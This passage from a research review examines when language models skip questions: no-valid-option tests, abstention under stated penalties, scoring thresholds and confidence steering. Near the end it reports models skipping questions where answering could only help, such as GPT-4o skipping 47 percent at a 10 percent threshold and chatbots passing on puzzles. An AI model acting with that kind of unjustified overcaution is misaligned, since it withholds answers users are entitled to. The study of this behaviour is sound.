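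| Model | Warning | No hint | Told to choose | Accuracy with a correct option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 97% | 65% | 57% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 100% | 43% | 92% | 95% |
| Qwen2-Math 7B, base | 100% | 99% | 96% | 100% |
| Qwen2-Math 7B, aligned | 53% | 16% | 16% | 89% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet nearly always objected after a warning and almost never without one. Its arithmetic was the same in both cases, so ignorance can't explain why it chose wrong options without a warning. GPT-4o kept choosing wrong options even after the warning.

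The last two rows compare a base model with a version trained further on human preferences. Góral and colleagues suggest that training a model to be helpful can make it less willing to object. Some evidence supports this, but it isn't a general rule. Without a hint, DeepSeekMath 7B objected 92 percent of the time as a base model and 12 percent after instruction tuning, but 100 percent after further training on preferences. The exact wording of the instruction also mattered. Llama 3.1 405B objected an average of 80 percent of the time across six versions of the instruction to give only a letter, compared with 43 percent for the original.

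People also sometimes choose an option when none is correct. Góral and colleagues gave 50 people 27 ordinary questions and 3 trick questions without a correct option. On average, participants got 26.5 of the ordinary questions right and noticed 2.02 of the trick questions, but 14 people noticed none. The other 36 must therefore have noticed 101 of their 108 trick questions, so at most 21 of the 50 participants missed any. This contradicts the paper's conclusion that over 80 percent struggled with the trick questions. Most participants apparently either objected consistently or assumed that they had to choose.

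These models had no permitted way to object, so it's unclear how many would have used one. In *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, Kim and Jung (2026) provided one by letting models write ABSTAIN. They took 1,118 mathematics questions with ten options each and removed the correct option. They had already discarded 119 other questions because the answer key was wrong or another option could also be correct. One discarded question asked for the ratio of 15 toucans to 60 parrots and listed both 1:04 and 15:60 as options.

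A wrong choice might mean that the model couldn't solve the problem. Kim and Jung therefore looked separately at the questions that a model had answered correctly in every run before the right option was removed. Each prompt included one of three instructions and a scoring rule: four points for a correct answer, minus one for a wrong answer and zero for ABSTAIN. The table shows how often models still chose a wrong option on questions they could solve.

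| Model | "Maximise your expected score" | "Abstain if unsure" | "Abstain if no choice is correct" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 23.5% | 21.5% | 12.8% |
| GPT-5 nano | 23.4% | 20.8% | 15.5% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 41.1% | 48.2% | 27.6% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 75.7% | 65.0% | 45.5% |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 31.2% | 32.5% | 9.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 21.7% | 22.8% | 13.6% |

The instructions in the table are paraphrases. The instruction about being unsure helped only three of the six models, and the other three did slightly or clearly worse with it than with the instruction about the score. This is probably because a model that has worked out the answer and can't find it in the list isn't unsure, so the instruction gives it no reason to skip. The third instruction describes this situation correctly, and it reduced wrong choices in every model.

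Even with the clearest instruction, wrong choices remained common, including among newer or larger models. On questions they could solve, GPT-5 chose a wrong option in 10.2 percent of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 in 19.4 percent. The models reasoned in writing before they answered, so they could have compared their result with the listed options. Some of the remaining errors may come from ambiguous questions, since removing faulty questions had already lowered each rate by about three percentage points.

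Changing the penalty for a wrong answer from half a point to two points made almost no difference, and no model's rate varied by more than 1.5 percentage points. For a model that knows every option is wrong, any penalty makes ABSTAIN the better choice and a larger one adds no new reason to abstain, so this result doesn't show that the models ignored the penalty. The experiment is much better evidence about the effect of instructions than about sensitivity to the size of the penalty.

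### Skips after a long conversation

Text earlier in a conversation can also affect how often a model skips. In *Is Length Really A Liability?*, Neergaard, Qiu and Chersoni (2026) asked three small open models 999 BoolQ questions and told them to answer "YES, NO or 'I don't know'". They asked each question on its own and at the end of conversations of 6, 11, 16 and 21 turns.

| Model, question on its own | Correct | Wrong | "I don't know" | Correct among yes and no answers |
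|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 72% | 19% | 10% | 79% |
| Phi-4 mini | 61% | 38% | 1% | 62% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 14% | 44% | 42% | 24% |

One model chose the skip label in 1 percent of its replies, and DeepSeek chose it in 42 percent. DeepSeek's high skip rate is poor evidence of caution, because when it did answer, it was right only 24 percent of the time, while guessing should give about 50 percent. Lack of knowledge doesn't explain such a low score, so there may be a problem with the prompt or with how the researchers recorded the replies.

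There were four kinds of conversation. One consisted of procedural confirmations unrelated to the final question, another covered related topics, a third used made-up terms, and the fourth was meant to steer the model towards the wrong answer.

As the conversations became longer, procedural confirmations made Phi-4 mini and Qwen2.5 more likely to say "I don't know" relative to giving a wrong answer, but made DeepSeek less likely to. The confirmations contained no information about the final question, so a skip rate must depend partly on something other than missing knowledge.

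In misleading conversations, each additional turn made Qwen2.5 less likely to answer correctly or to skip, relative to answering wrongly. According to the fitted statistical model, 15 extra turns cut the odds of "I don't know" against a wrong answer to about a third of what they had been. Phi-4 mini and DeepSeek became more likely to say "I don't know" in the same conversations. Neergaard and colleagues conclude that length isn't harmful in itself and that its effect depends on the model and the conversation. Three small models are too few to establish how common each pattern is, but the results show that a skip rate measured on single questions may not hold in longer conversations.

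### Caution or compliance with a label

Frequent skipping may be caution, where the model detects that it has no good answer, or a form of compliance, where the model favours the skip label because the prompt lists it as a permitted answer.

Some of the evidence supports compliance as the explanation. In one version of their test, Ling and colleagues added a suggested answer. GPT-3.5 and Llama 3.1 8B then got every "unknown" problem right and every true or false problem wrong, as a model would if it always answered "unknown". GPT-4o got 93 percent of the "unknown" problems right but only 21 percent of the others. Song and colleagues' results for Qwen also support compliance, because the model skipped many questions that it had answered correctly without the option to skip. But the models in Kim and Jung's experiment often didn't choose ABSTAIN when it was the right answer, so they can't have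 had a strong general tendency to skip.

For factual questions, a tester can distinguish between the two interpretations by asking the skipped questions again without the option to skip. Suppose two models each skip 40 of 100 true-or-false questions, and each gets 74 right when it has to answer all 100.

| Invented model | Accuracy on the 60 questions it had answered | Accuracy on the 40 questions it had skipped |
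|---|---|---|
| Skips when it lacks knowledge | 90% | 50% |
| Skips without regard to its knowledge | 74% | 74% |

The first model skipped the questions on which it could only guess, while the second skipped questions regardless of whether it could answer them. A real model will probably fall in between, and the gap between the two accuracies measures how well its skips pick out the questions on which it would have to guess. Very easy questions provide another check, because a model that skips only when it would have to guess should answer "Is Paris in France?"

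The tester can also change the skip option's label or position while keeping its meaning. For example, "I don't know" can become "C", with C defined as "I don't know", or move from last place to first. A cautious model should still skip the same questions. A large change would mean that the model had chosen some skips because of the option's wording or position. Changing the definition is a poor test, since a cautious model should respond to a new definition.

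Opinion questions have no correct answers, so accuracy can't show what a skip means. Instead, the tester can ask each skipped question again as a flip pair without the skip option, in both printed orders. If the model has no view, its stance should be close to zero once the format effects cancel out. A clear and consistent stance would suggest that the model skipped either because it was declining to state a view or because it was responding to the label. Changing the instructions can then help tell these apart. Permission to discuss the topic should reduce skips caused by a rule against taking sides, but there is no obvious reason for it to reduce skips caused by the label.

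## When skipping pays: the arithmetic of penalties

An instruction such as "abstain if unsure" doesn't specify how unsure a model has to be. Assigning points to answers and skips can set that threshold for factual questions, because skipping is worthwhile whenever it scores more on average than the model's best answer.

### The break-even probability

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses λ points and a skip loses c points. If the model's best answer has a probability p of being correct, its expected score is

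p − λ(1 − p) = p(1 + λ) − λ

A skip always scores −c. Answering therefore pays when p(1 + λ) − λ is greater than −c, or

p > (λ − c) / (1 + λ)

With λ = 4, the threshold for answering is 0.8 if a skip scores 0 and 0.6 if a skip loses 1 point. A model that is 70 percent sure has an expected score of 0.7 − 4 × 0.3 = −0.5 points if it answers. That is worse than 0 but better than −1, so the model should skip under the first rule and answer under the second.

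Most benchmarks give 1 point for a correct answer and nothing for an error or a skip. λ and c are then both 0, so the threshold is also 0 and even a wild guess is better than a skip. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) checked ten popular evaluations and found that nine graded answers only as right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know".

The formula also predicts how coverage should change with the penalty for skipping. Suppose a model answers true-or-false questions and its confidence in each answer equals its probability of being correct. These probabilities are spread evenly between 0.5 and 1, and the penalty for an error stays at 4 points.

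| Cost of a skip | Threshold | Coverage | Accuracy when it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 | 40% | 90% |
| 0.5 | 0.7 | 60% | 85% |
| 1 | 0.6 | 80% | 80% |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 100% | 75% |

The model knows equally much in every row. Its accuracy falls because the cost of skipping makes it worthwhile to answer harder questions.

A tester can't see a real model's probabilities but can still check some consequences of the rule. As Moon (2026) points out in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, a model with fixed beliefs that follows the rule will never skip a question at one threshold and then answer it at a higher one.

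### The limit with two options

If either yes or no must be correct, their probabilities add up to 1 and the better answer has a probability of at least 0.5. Skipping can then pay only if the threshold is above 0.5, so it never pays when

λ ≤ 1 + 2c

If a skip scores 0, skipping only makes sense when the penalty for an error is more than 1 point. If a skip loses 1 point, the penalty has to be more than 3.

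A test below this line can't detect sensible skipping, because a model that can identify exactly when it is guessing should answer every question, just as a model that can't skip would. The test is useful as a control, since it measures how often a model skips when skipping never gains points.

Some published penalties are too low to make skipping pay on yes or no questions. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) used error penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9 points, with no penalty for skipping. Its questions asked for facts such as the years somebody was vice president, where a model's best guess may have only a 10 percent chance of being right. A 1-point penalty is enough to make skipping such a question pay, but on a yes or no question only the penalties of 3 and 9 points could do so.

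Suppose a correct answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses λ points and a skip loses c points. With k options, skipping never improves the expected score when λ ≤ (1 + kc) / (k − 1). For four options and no penalty for skipping, this limit is a third of a point.

These limits assume that one of the options is correct. If the question may be ill-posed, like the one about the age of the present king of France, yes and no can each have a probability below 0.5 of being correct, and skipping can be the better choice at a lower penalty.

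They also assume that a wrong yes loses as many points as a wrong no. *What are the Differences between Bayesian Classifiers and Mutual-Information Classifiers?* (Hu, 2011) derives the thresholds for unequal penalties. Suppose skipping loses nothing, a wrong yes loses 9 points and a wrong no loses 1. Answering yes is then better than skipping only if the probability of yes is above 0.9, while answering no is better if the probability of no is above 0.5. If the probability of yes is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions, a model that maximizes its expected score will answer yes to 10 percent of them, answer no to 50 percent and skip 40 percent. A tester who overlooked the unequal penalties would mistake this for a strong bias towards no.

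### Chow's reject rule and exam marks

C. K. Chow, who had worked on machines that recognise printed characters, published the rule in 1970 as a way to decide when a machine should reject an input instead of classifying it. *Probability of Error, Equivocation, and the Chernoff Bound* (Hellman and Raviv, 1970) gives the version for two classes. The machine rejects an input if the probability of the more likely class is below a threshold of at least ½, and the relative penalties for errors and rejections determine that threshold.

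A modern statement appears in *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* by Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues (2020). A correct classification costs nothing, an error costs 1 and a rejection costs d. The best policy is to classify only if the most probable class has a probability above 1 − d. With d = 0.2, a yes or no classifier should answer yes if the probability of yes is above 0.8, answer no if it is below 0.2, and otherwise reject. In terms of the points used above,

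d = (1 + c) / (1 + λ)

This is the loss from skipping rather than answering correctly, divided by the loss from answering wrongly rather than correctly. Charoenphakdee and colleagues consider only values of d below 0.5, which for two classes is the same limit as before.

They also observe that the decision doesn't require an exact probability. If the threshold is 0.8, the decision is the same whether the true probability is 0.88 or 0.96. A language model that can tell which questions are above the threshold could therefore skip perfectly even if it is poor at stating percentages.

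Exams that deduct marks for wrong answers use the same principle. Kalai and colleagues' 2025 paper lists several, including India's JEE, NEET and GATE exams and earlier versions of the American SAT and GRE. A deduction of 1/(k − 1) marks makes a blind guess among k options worth nothing on average. The deduction is a quarter of a mark with five options and a full mark on a true-or-false question. A candidate who can rule out one of five options still gains on average by guessing among the rest, so a deduction of this size discourages only blind guesses.

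Exam instructions usually state the deduction for a wrong answer, and Kalai and colleagues want tests of language models to state it too. If the penalty is hidden, a model that skips often will do better when the penalty is high, and one that rarely skips will do better when it is low. If the penalty is stated, a single model could adjust how often it skips and do well in both cases.

### Different points with the same incentive

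The two papers by Kalai and colleagues use different scoring rules that create the same incentive. In the 2025 paper, a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses t/(1 − t) and "I don't know" scores 0. The 2026 experiments mainly used a rule under which a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one scores 0 and a skip earns t. Subtracting t from all three scores and dividing by 1 − t produces the 2025 rule. Neither step changes which choice has the highest expected score, so under both rules answering has a higher expected score than skipping when p, the probability of being correct, is greater than t.

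Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, use a third version, with 1 − t for a correct answer, −t for a wrong one and 0 for a skip. The expected score of answering is then simply p − t. For any set of points in which a correct answer scores more than a skip and a skip more than an error, the threshold is

(skip − wrong) / (correct − wrong)

All the rules in this table have a threshold of 0.75.

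| Correct | Wrong | Skip | Form of the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.75 | Reward for skipping, Kalai and colleagues in 2026 |
| 1 | −3 | 0 | Penalty for errors, Kalai and colleagues in 2025 |
| 0.25 | −0.75 | 0 | Terven and colleagues |
| 0 | −1 | −0.25 | Chow's costs, written as points |
| 1 | −7 | −1 | Penalties for errors and skips |

The 2025 paper gives the penalty for t = 0.75 as 2 points, but its own formula gives 3, as does the 2026 paper. Anyone who copies the 2025 prompt with a penalty of 2 would lower the threshold to about 0.67.

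A charge for skipping can also be converted into a different penalty for errors. Adding c to every score and dividing by 1 + c makes skipping free and changes the error penalty to

(λ − c) / (1 + c)

With λ = 4 and c = 1, the new penalty is 1.5 points. So on factual questions, penalizing skips gives a model the same incentive as reducing the penalty for errors.

Equivalent rules let a tester separate the effect of the incentive from the effect of its wording. Suppose a model skips 40 percent of questions when it loses 3 points for an error, and 15 percent when it gets 0.75 points for a skip. If the gap is too large to be chance, the model is reacting to the wording. It may be more sensitive to the word "lose", for instance, or may have trouble working out the threshold from one of the rules. The second explanation is less likely if the prompt states the threshold alongside the points, as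 Kalai and colleagues' prompts do.

Rewarding skips and penalizing errors favor the same decisions, but scores on the two scales must be converted before they can be compared. If a skip earns 0.75, a model that always skips scores 0.75, so a model that scores 0.70 has done worse than one that never answers. On the penalty scale, where always skipping scores 0, the same result is −0.2. Moon notes that when skips earn a reward, the possible gain over always skipping shrinks as the threshold rises. At a threshold of 0.9, a gain of 0.5 on the penalty scale becomes 0.05 on the reward scale. Averages over several thresholds can therefore rank models differently on the two scales.

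### Opinion questions

The question of whether cities should ban private cars has no correct answer, so p has no meaning and no answer can incur the penalty λ. If yes and no both score 0, a skip that loses any points scores worse than either answer. If both earn a point, even a skip that loses no points scores worse.

In the invented example about private cars, a one-point penalty for skipping reduced the skips from 48 to 12 in 100 runs. A model that maximized only its points would never have skipped. In the remaining 12 runs, either something other than points led the model to skip, such as a rule against taking sides, or the model disregarded the points.

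The scoring also gives the model no reason to prefer yes to no, so it can't explain how the lost skips were split. If none of the original answers changed sides, 22 of the 36 lost skips became yeses and 14 became noes. The model may have leaned slightly towards yes on the question, or the split may reflect a word or position effect, which tends to matter most when a model is undecided. A skip penalty may therefore raise coverage by adding the answers that reveal least about the model's stance.

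Mentioning a penalty for wrong answers would make an opinion question harder to interpret. The model might infer that the tester has a correct answer in mind and try to guess it. Then p would be the probability of matching the tester's view, and a model that couldn't guess that view would have good reason to skip.

### Does raising the cost measure reluctance?

A tester might raise c step by step and treat the point at which a model starts to answer an opinion question as a measure of its reluctance. If yes and no both score 0, the argument has four premises:

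1. The model understands that a skip loses c points and that neither yes nor no can lose any.
2. The points carry some weight in its choice.
3. Its reluctance to answer also carries weight, equal to that of losing r points.
4. Raising c changes nothing else that affects the choice.

The model therefore skips when r is greater than c and begins to answer when c reaches r.

The first premise is easy to check by asking the model what each reply would score. The third is less certain because a point has no fixed value. Losing one point could seem serious in a test of ten questions and trivial in a test of a thousand. We may be able to rank questions by r for one model under one prompt, but an r of 3 for one model and 5 for another doesn't show that the second is more reluctant.

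The fourth premise is doubtful because a penalty for skipping also signals that the tester wants an answer. Claude Haiku 4.5's reply about eating meat showed that a plain demand can be enough to get one. If asking the model not to skip reduces skips as much as a penalty does, there is no evidence that the model is weighing points.

The most serious objection is to the second premise. During training, a reward changes the model itself, whereas points in a prompt are only text, and there is no obvious reason they would affect the answers of a model never trained with such points as rewards. In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) used actual rewards to train a small model on logic puzzles. It gained one point for a correct answer, got none for a skip and lost one for an error. The model learned to skip about 60 percent of the hard puzzles and only 10 percent of the easier ones.

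But text can influence a model without being a reward, since following instructions is a large part of what chat models learn. Stated penalties barely changed the behavior of the 11 leading models that Mohamadi and colleagues tested, but four models in Kalai and colleagues' 2026 study skipped more as the threshold rose. Training can also connect the text to a reward. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) describes a method that teaches models to adapt their skipping to a confidence target in the prompt. The second premise may therefore hold for only some models.

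Factual questions can be used to test this, since the formula predicts how coverage on them should change as c rises. If a model's coverage doesn't change with c even on factual questions where it is unsure of the answer, its continued skipping on opinion questions isn't evidence of strong reluctance.

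## Whether models skip according to the stated penalty

A model that followed a scoring rule would skip more questions as the threshold rose, starting with the ones it was least likely to get right. Researchers have tested this mainly on factual questions, with a penalty for errors or a reward for skipping. Most of the models changed how often they skipped by much less than the rule required, and some reacted far more to the wording of the prompt than to the number in it.

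### Naming the skip and raising the threshold

Moon compared the effects of wording and number directly in four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters (OLMo 2, OLMo 3, Tulu 3 and SmolLM3). Moon tested three checkpoints of each model, saved at successive stages of training, on 500 short trivia questions. The test used Kalai and colleagues' 2026 rule, in which a skip earns points equal to the threshold. Moon asked every question with and without an extra line: "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'."

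| Average share skipped | No rule | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.75 | Threshold 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the line | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| With the line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |

At a threshold of 0.75, the line raised skipping from 20 to 91 percent. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 should have increased skipping, but skipping fell slightly, by 0.8 points with the line and 5.5 points without it. With the line, the models skipped just as often when they needed only even odds of being right, so a tester who saw only the 91 percent might wrongly conclude that they were obeying a strict rule.

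The line both names a reply for skipping and restricts the model to a short answer. Results with other wordings at the same threshold suggest that naming the reply matters more than restricting its length. "Keep your reply to a few words" lowered skipping from 20 to 9 percent, while permission to say "I don't know", with no threshold, raised it to 55 percent.

Two further prompts gave the same incentive to skip but used different point values. The models skipped 24 percent of the questions when a wrong answer lost 3 points, and 35 percent when a skip earned 0.75 points. The prompts also differed in other ways, so the reward for skipping may not explain the whole gap.

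Without the line, the models skipped only 24 percent of the questions at the lowest threshold and still didn't skip more at the higher ones, so the −0.8 is probably not only due to a skip rate of 93 percent having little room to rise. Moon also tested eight other open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. With the line, four of them skipped between 38 and 66 percent of the questions, and raising the threshold added at most 3.4 points.

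The objection does weaken one inference, because the flat skip rate with the line could reflect low confidence rather than disobedience. A model that thought each of its answers more likely wrong than right would obey the rule by skipping everything at all three thresholds. The released version of OLMo 3 skipped 483 of the 500 questions at a threshold of 0.5, and when it had to answer those questions, it got only 32 percent right. A model that can't tell which ones it knows should skip them all.

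Low confidence can't explain the results without the line. The models skipped at one threshold and answered at a higher one on an average of 13.5 percent of the questions, with checkpoints ranging from 1.4 to 40.1 percent. A model with fixed beliefs that followed the rule would never do this. Moon notes that the stated threshold might change a model's beliefs, which would make some of these reversals legitimate. That explanation seems strained for a checkpoint that reversed on 40 percent of the questions.

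### When the probability is known

A model might ignore the threshold because it doesn't know how likely its answer is to be right. Moon tested this by supplying the probability. Each prompt showed a model its own answer to one of 50 questions, stated a probability between 20 and 95 percent that the answer was correct, and gave the rule. The model then chose whether to give the answer or abstain.

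Moon's measure gives a score of 1 to a model that switches between skipping and answering exactly at the threshold, and 0 to one that ignores the threshold. The 12 checkpoints averaged 0.037. However, a model with its switching points in the right places can score 0.22 or even 0.05 if it changes its decision gradually, so the switching points are easier to interpret than the scores. The released OLMo 3 was equally likely to give or withhold an answer at a stated probability of 55 percent when the threshold was 50, 64 percent when it was 75, and 68 percent when it was 90. Its switching point therefore rose by only about a third as much as the threshold, while Tulu 3's moved in the wrong direction.

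The probe didn't remove all uncertainty, because Tulu 3 and SmolLM3 weighted their own assessment of the answer about as heavily as the stated probability. *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* (2025) avoids this problem by using a task with no question, a bet on which of four closed boxes contains a prize. It compares this bet with graduate-level science questions from the GPQA benchmark, which also have four options. Skipping always scores 0 in both tasks. The table gives the range across GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

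| Points if right / wrong | Best policy | Skipped, science questions | Skipped, boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 / −1 | Always skip | 6–42% | 93–99% |
| 1 / −8 | Skip unless about 89% sure | 5–22% | 97–100% |
| 1 / −4 | Skip unless 80% sure | 4–16% | 98–100% |
| 4 / −1 | Never skip | 4–6% | 2–8% |
| 8 / −1 | Never skip | 3–6% | 0–5% |
| 1 / 0 | Never skip | 1–2% | 0% |

In the boxes task, the chance of being right is always 25 percent, so the best policy is to skip in the first three rows and open a box in the last three. All three models came close to this. On the science questions, their skipping changed in the right direction, but by far too little.

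The first row is the most informative because no answer could gain a point there, so a model could identify skipping as safe without estimating its confidence. The models still answered 58 to 94 percent of the science questions. A model lost nothing by giving an answer it was certain of, but these questions are too hard for the models to have been certain of most of their answers.

The models' written reasoning suggests that they went wrong on the science questions by not calculating the expected score. Only 4 of 100 samples from these questions included that calculation, compared with 95 of 100 in the boxes task. One reply gave a confidence of 95 percent but concluded that a possible loss of 8 points outweighed a possible gain of 1, although the expected score for answering was 0.95 − 0.05 × 8 = 0.55 points.

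The three models could therefore do the arithmetic but rarely did it while also solving a problem. Asking for the answer, the confidence and the final choice in separate steps improved their scores. Moon found a similar gap in small models. Their average score on the probe rose from 0.037 to 0.182 when the prompt contained no actual question. A model that does well on such a probe may still not apply the rule elsewhere. Qwen3-14B and Phi-4 scored 0.46 and 0.31 on the probe, but with the "I abstain" line, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 increased their skipping by only about 3 points.

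### Larger models and penalties of up to 100 points

Mohamadi and colleagues tested 11 models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, on three sets of questions. They ran each set with no penalty and with penalties of 1, 5, 25 and 100 points per error. On MedQA, a set of 1,273 medical exam questions, no model chose "I don't know" in about 70,000 replies, although the prompt listed it as a fifth option.

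Between 6 and 36 percent of the answers were wrong, depending on the model and the penalty. With a penalty of 100 points, a model that is wrong 6 percent of the time scores 0.94 − 6, or about −5 points per question, while skipping every question would score 0.

The results on GPQA were different. GPT-4o skipped 4.9 percent of these questions without a penalty and 20.8 percent with a penalty of 100 points, and DeepSeek's chat model went from 1.6 to 10.9 percent. Mohamadi and colleagues describe leading models as blind to penalties, which is too strong for these two. But GPT-4o should have skipped far more than a fifth of the questions, because with a 100-point penalty a model should answer only if it is at least 99 percent confident, and even the most accurate model in the test got only about three quarters of the GPQA questions right.

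Question difficulty probably explains some of the contrast with MedQA, since a model that is usually right is uncertain less often. It may also explain why listing a skip option had no effect on MedQA, even though a similar change made Moon's small models skip nearly every question. Those models got only 35 to 61 percent of the trivia questions right when they had to answer.

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, repeated the exercise with somewhat newer models, such as Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 mini and DeepSeek V3.2. Their test, RiskEval, also used penalties of up to 100 points. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of extremely hard questions that most of these models usually get wrong, skip rates barely changed as the penalty rose.

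The response was clearer in Kalai and colleagues' 2026 study, where GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 all skipped more as the threshold rose. Moon quotes the models' scores on the scale where skipping everything earns 0. They ranged from −0.31 to −0.05 at a threshold of 0.75 and from −1.50 to −1.01 at 0.9.

These scores put a limit on how well the four models chose. At a threshold of 0.9, an error loses 9 points, so the average score is

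coverage × (10a − 9)

where a is the accuracy on the questions that the model answered. Coverage can't exceed 1, so a score of −1.01 means that a was at most 0.80. None of the four models can have been right on more than about 80 percent of the questions it answered, although the rule told it to answer only when it was at least 90 percent sure. They responded to the threshold but were too confident, or didn't respond enough, or both. They were leading models at the end of 2025, and newer ones may do better.

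Whether a prompt rewards skipping or penalises errors may matter more than the number of points. Moon reports that I-CALM, a study by Zong and colleagues (2026), found models' decisions to skip far more sensitive to the reward for skipping than to the penalty for errors. The two are interchangeable for a model that maximises its score. The finding seems to conflict with Moon's own results, because the threshold in Moon's prompts was the reward for skipping, and raising it had little effect. Moon suggests that the presence of a reward matters more than its size. Kim and Jung likewise found that an instruction to abstain affected skipping more than the size of the penalty did.

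### How confidence influences skipping

Wang and colleagues asked the models how sure they were of their answers. The stated confidence barely changed with the penalty, as it should, since the penalty doesn't affect whether an answer is correct. But the models' decisions about whether to answer often contradicted it. On Humanity's Last Exam, GPT-5 nano reported an average confidence of 51 percent. With penalties of 10 points or more, answering is worthwhile only at a confidence of at least 91 percent, but the model's decisions matched its stated confidence only 19 percent of the time. Telling the models to use their confidence when deciding whether to skip made almost no difference.

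Wang and colleagues then ignored the models' decisions to answer or skip and applied the threshold to their stated confidence instead. On a scale adjusted for the size of the penalty, this raised GPT-5 nano's average score from −0.69 to just below 0 and Gemini 3 Flash's from −0.52 to −0.17. All ten models improved, but under heavy penalties none reached 0, the score for skipping everything, partly because they overstated their confidence. Gemini 3 Flash reported an average confidence of 89 percent, which was about 50 points too high.

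Moon corrected for overconfidence before applying the threshold. The small models answered every question, then judged in a new chat whether each answer was correct. Moon compared these judgments with the actual results to convert them into realistic probabilities, and counted an answer only if its probability exceeded the threshold.

| Threshold | Answered, model decides | Accuracy, model decides | Answered, outside rule | Accuracy, outside rule |
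|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7% | 82% | 46% | 71% |
| 0.75 | 9% | 84% | 17% | 82% |
| 0.9 | 8% | 81% | 4% | 89% |

With the "I abstain" line in the prompt, the models decided for themselves when to skip. At a threshold of 0.5, they skipped many questions they had a good chance of getting right. At 0.9, they answered more questions than the outside rule allowed, with 81 percent accuracy, and would have scored higher by skipping everything.

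The outside rule depends on suitable questions for the conversion. When Moon calculated the probabilities on one trivia collection, TriviaQA, and applied them to another, PopQA, the rule answered 29 percent of the questions at a threshold of 0.75 and scored lower than skipping every question would have. The gain at 0.5 also disappeared. A developer can force coverage to fall as the threshold rises, but can't be sure the remaining answers are good enough.

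Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, reached a more favourable conclusion about the models' own decisions. They first gave GPT-4o 1,000 factual questions with four options and estimated its confidence from the probabilities of its answers. It got 63.7 percent right. They then repeated the questions with a fifth option for skipping. They also warned the model that some questions might have no correct answer, although all of them did, and advised it that "it's better to be safe than sorry".

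GPT-4o now skipped 56.6 percent of the questions, and its earlier confidence was by far the best predictor of which ones. When its confidence was 10 percentage points higher, it was about 12 points less likely to skip. Question difficulty, the availability of relevant information and the topic added little to the prediction.

That is good evidence that confidence affects skipping, but it doesn't show that GPT-4o skipped well. Its accuracy on the questions it answered was 69.1 percent, only 5 points higher than in the first round. It gave 637 correct answers in the first round and 300 in the second. If its underlying answers stayed the same, it would have answered about 337 of the 566 skipped questions correctly, or 60 percent. The gap between 69 and 60 percent is small for a model whose confidence was higher for a right answer than for a wrong one in 90 percent of pairs.

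To test whether confidence affects skipping or is only correlated with it, Kumaran and colleagues used activation steering to change the internal activity of another model, Gemma 3 27B. They recorded its activity on 25 questions where it was confident and 25 where it wasn't, and calculated the average difference between the two sets. Adding this difference to the model's activity as it read new questions reduced skipping to 7.0 percent, and subtracting it increased skipping to 66.5 percent.

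The effect is large enough that confidence is hard to dismiss as a by-product, but the experiment doesn't isolate confidence perfectly. Kumaran and colleagues ranked the questions by the probability of the best answer minus the probability of the skip option, so the difference in activity may also affect skipping directly rather than through confidence. Their analysis attributes 67 percent of the effect to a shift in confidence, but it measures this shift partly by the probability of the skip option, which is very close to the outcome being explained.

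These findings are consistent with the weak response to stated penalties, since confidence can influence which questions a model skips even if the threshold in the prompt has little influence on how many it skips. Kumaran and colleagues also varied the threshold from 0 to 100 percent in steps of 10, and according to Moon, the models skipped more questions as it rose. But the result depended on the wording of the prompt. With the original prompt, Gemma skipped fewer than 5 percent of the questions until the threshold reached 80 percent. The researchers had another model write 20 paraphrases and chose one with which Gemma skipped every question at a threshold of 100 percent. They had reason to look for a prompt that worked, but the experiment therefore tests whether Gemma can follow a threshold, not whether it usually does.

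### Too much skipping

Models also skip when no scoring rule would justify it. In Kumaran and colleagues' threshold experiment, as Moon reports, GPT-4o skipped 47 percent of the questions when the prompt told it to skip only if its confidence was below 10 percent. Each question had four options, so even a blind guess had a 25 percent chance of being right, and the model had no reason to skip any question.

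The prompt may have encouraged these skips, because it described skipping as asking an "oracle" model for advice and attached no penalty to it. A model that prioritises correct information over the threshold could reasonably choose the oracle. That would explain the skips without any error in the model's confidence, but the stated threshold still wouldn't be controlling the decision.

The science questions in *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* offered no oracle, and unjustified skips were much rarer. The three models skipped 3 to 6 percent of the questions when a correct answer earned 8 points and an error lost 1. When errors carried no penalty, they still skipped 1 or 2 percent.

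In an informal experiment described on an internet forum, several chatbots received 20 very hard mathematics puzzles. A correct answer earned one point, errors carried no penalty, and the models could skip up to ten puzzles for no points. They typically skipped two or three, mostly the hardest, although an attempt could only help their score. They also skipped more when the prompt offered more skips, which a fixed confidence threshold wouldn't explain. The experiment has no systematic counts, so it is weak evidence of how common this behaviour is, but it suggests that models can treat the number of available skips as a hint about how many to use.

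Even when a model skips most questions, its remaining answers can be unreliable. Moon gave 200 questions from a harder factual test to the released OLMo 3, with a threshold of 0.75. The model skipped 88 percent of them and answered the other 24 incorrectly.

### Skips that a reply doesn't declare

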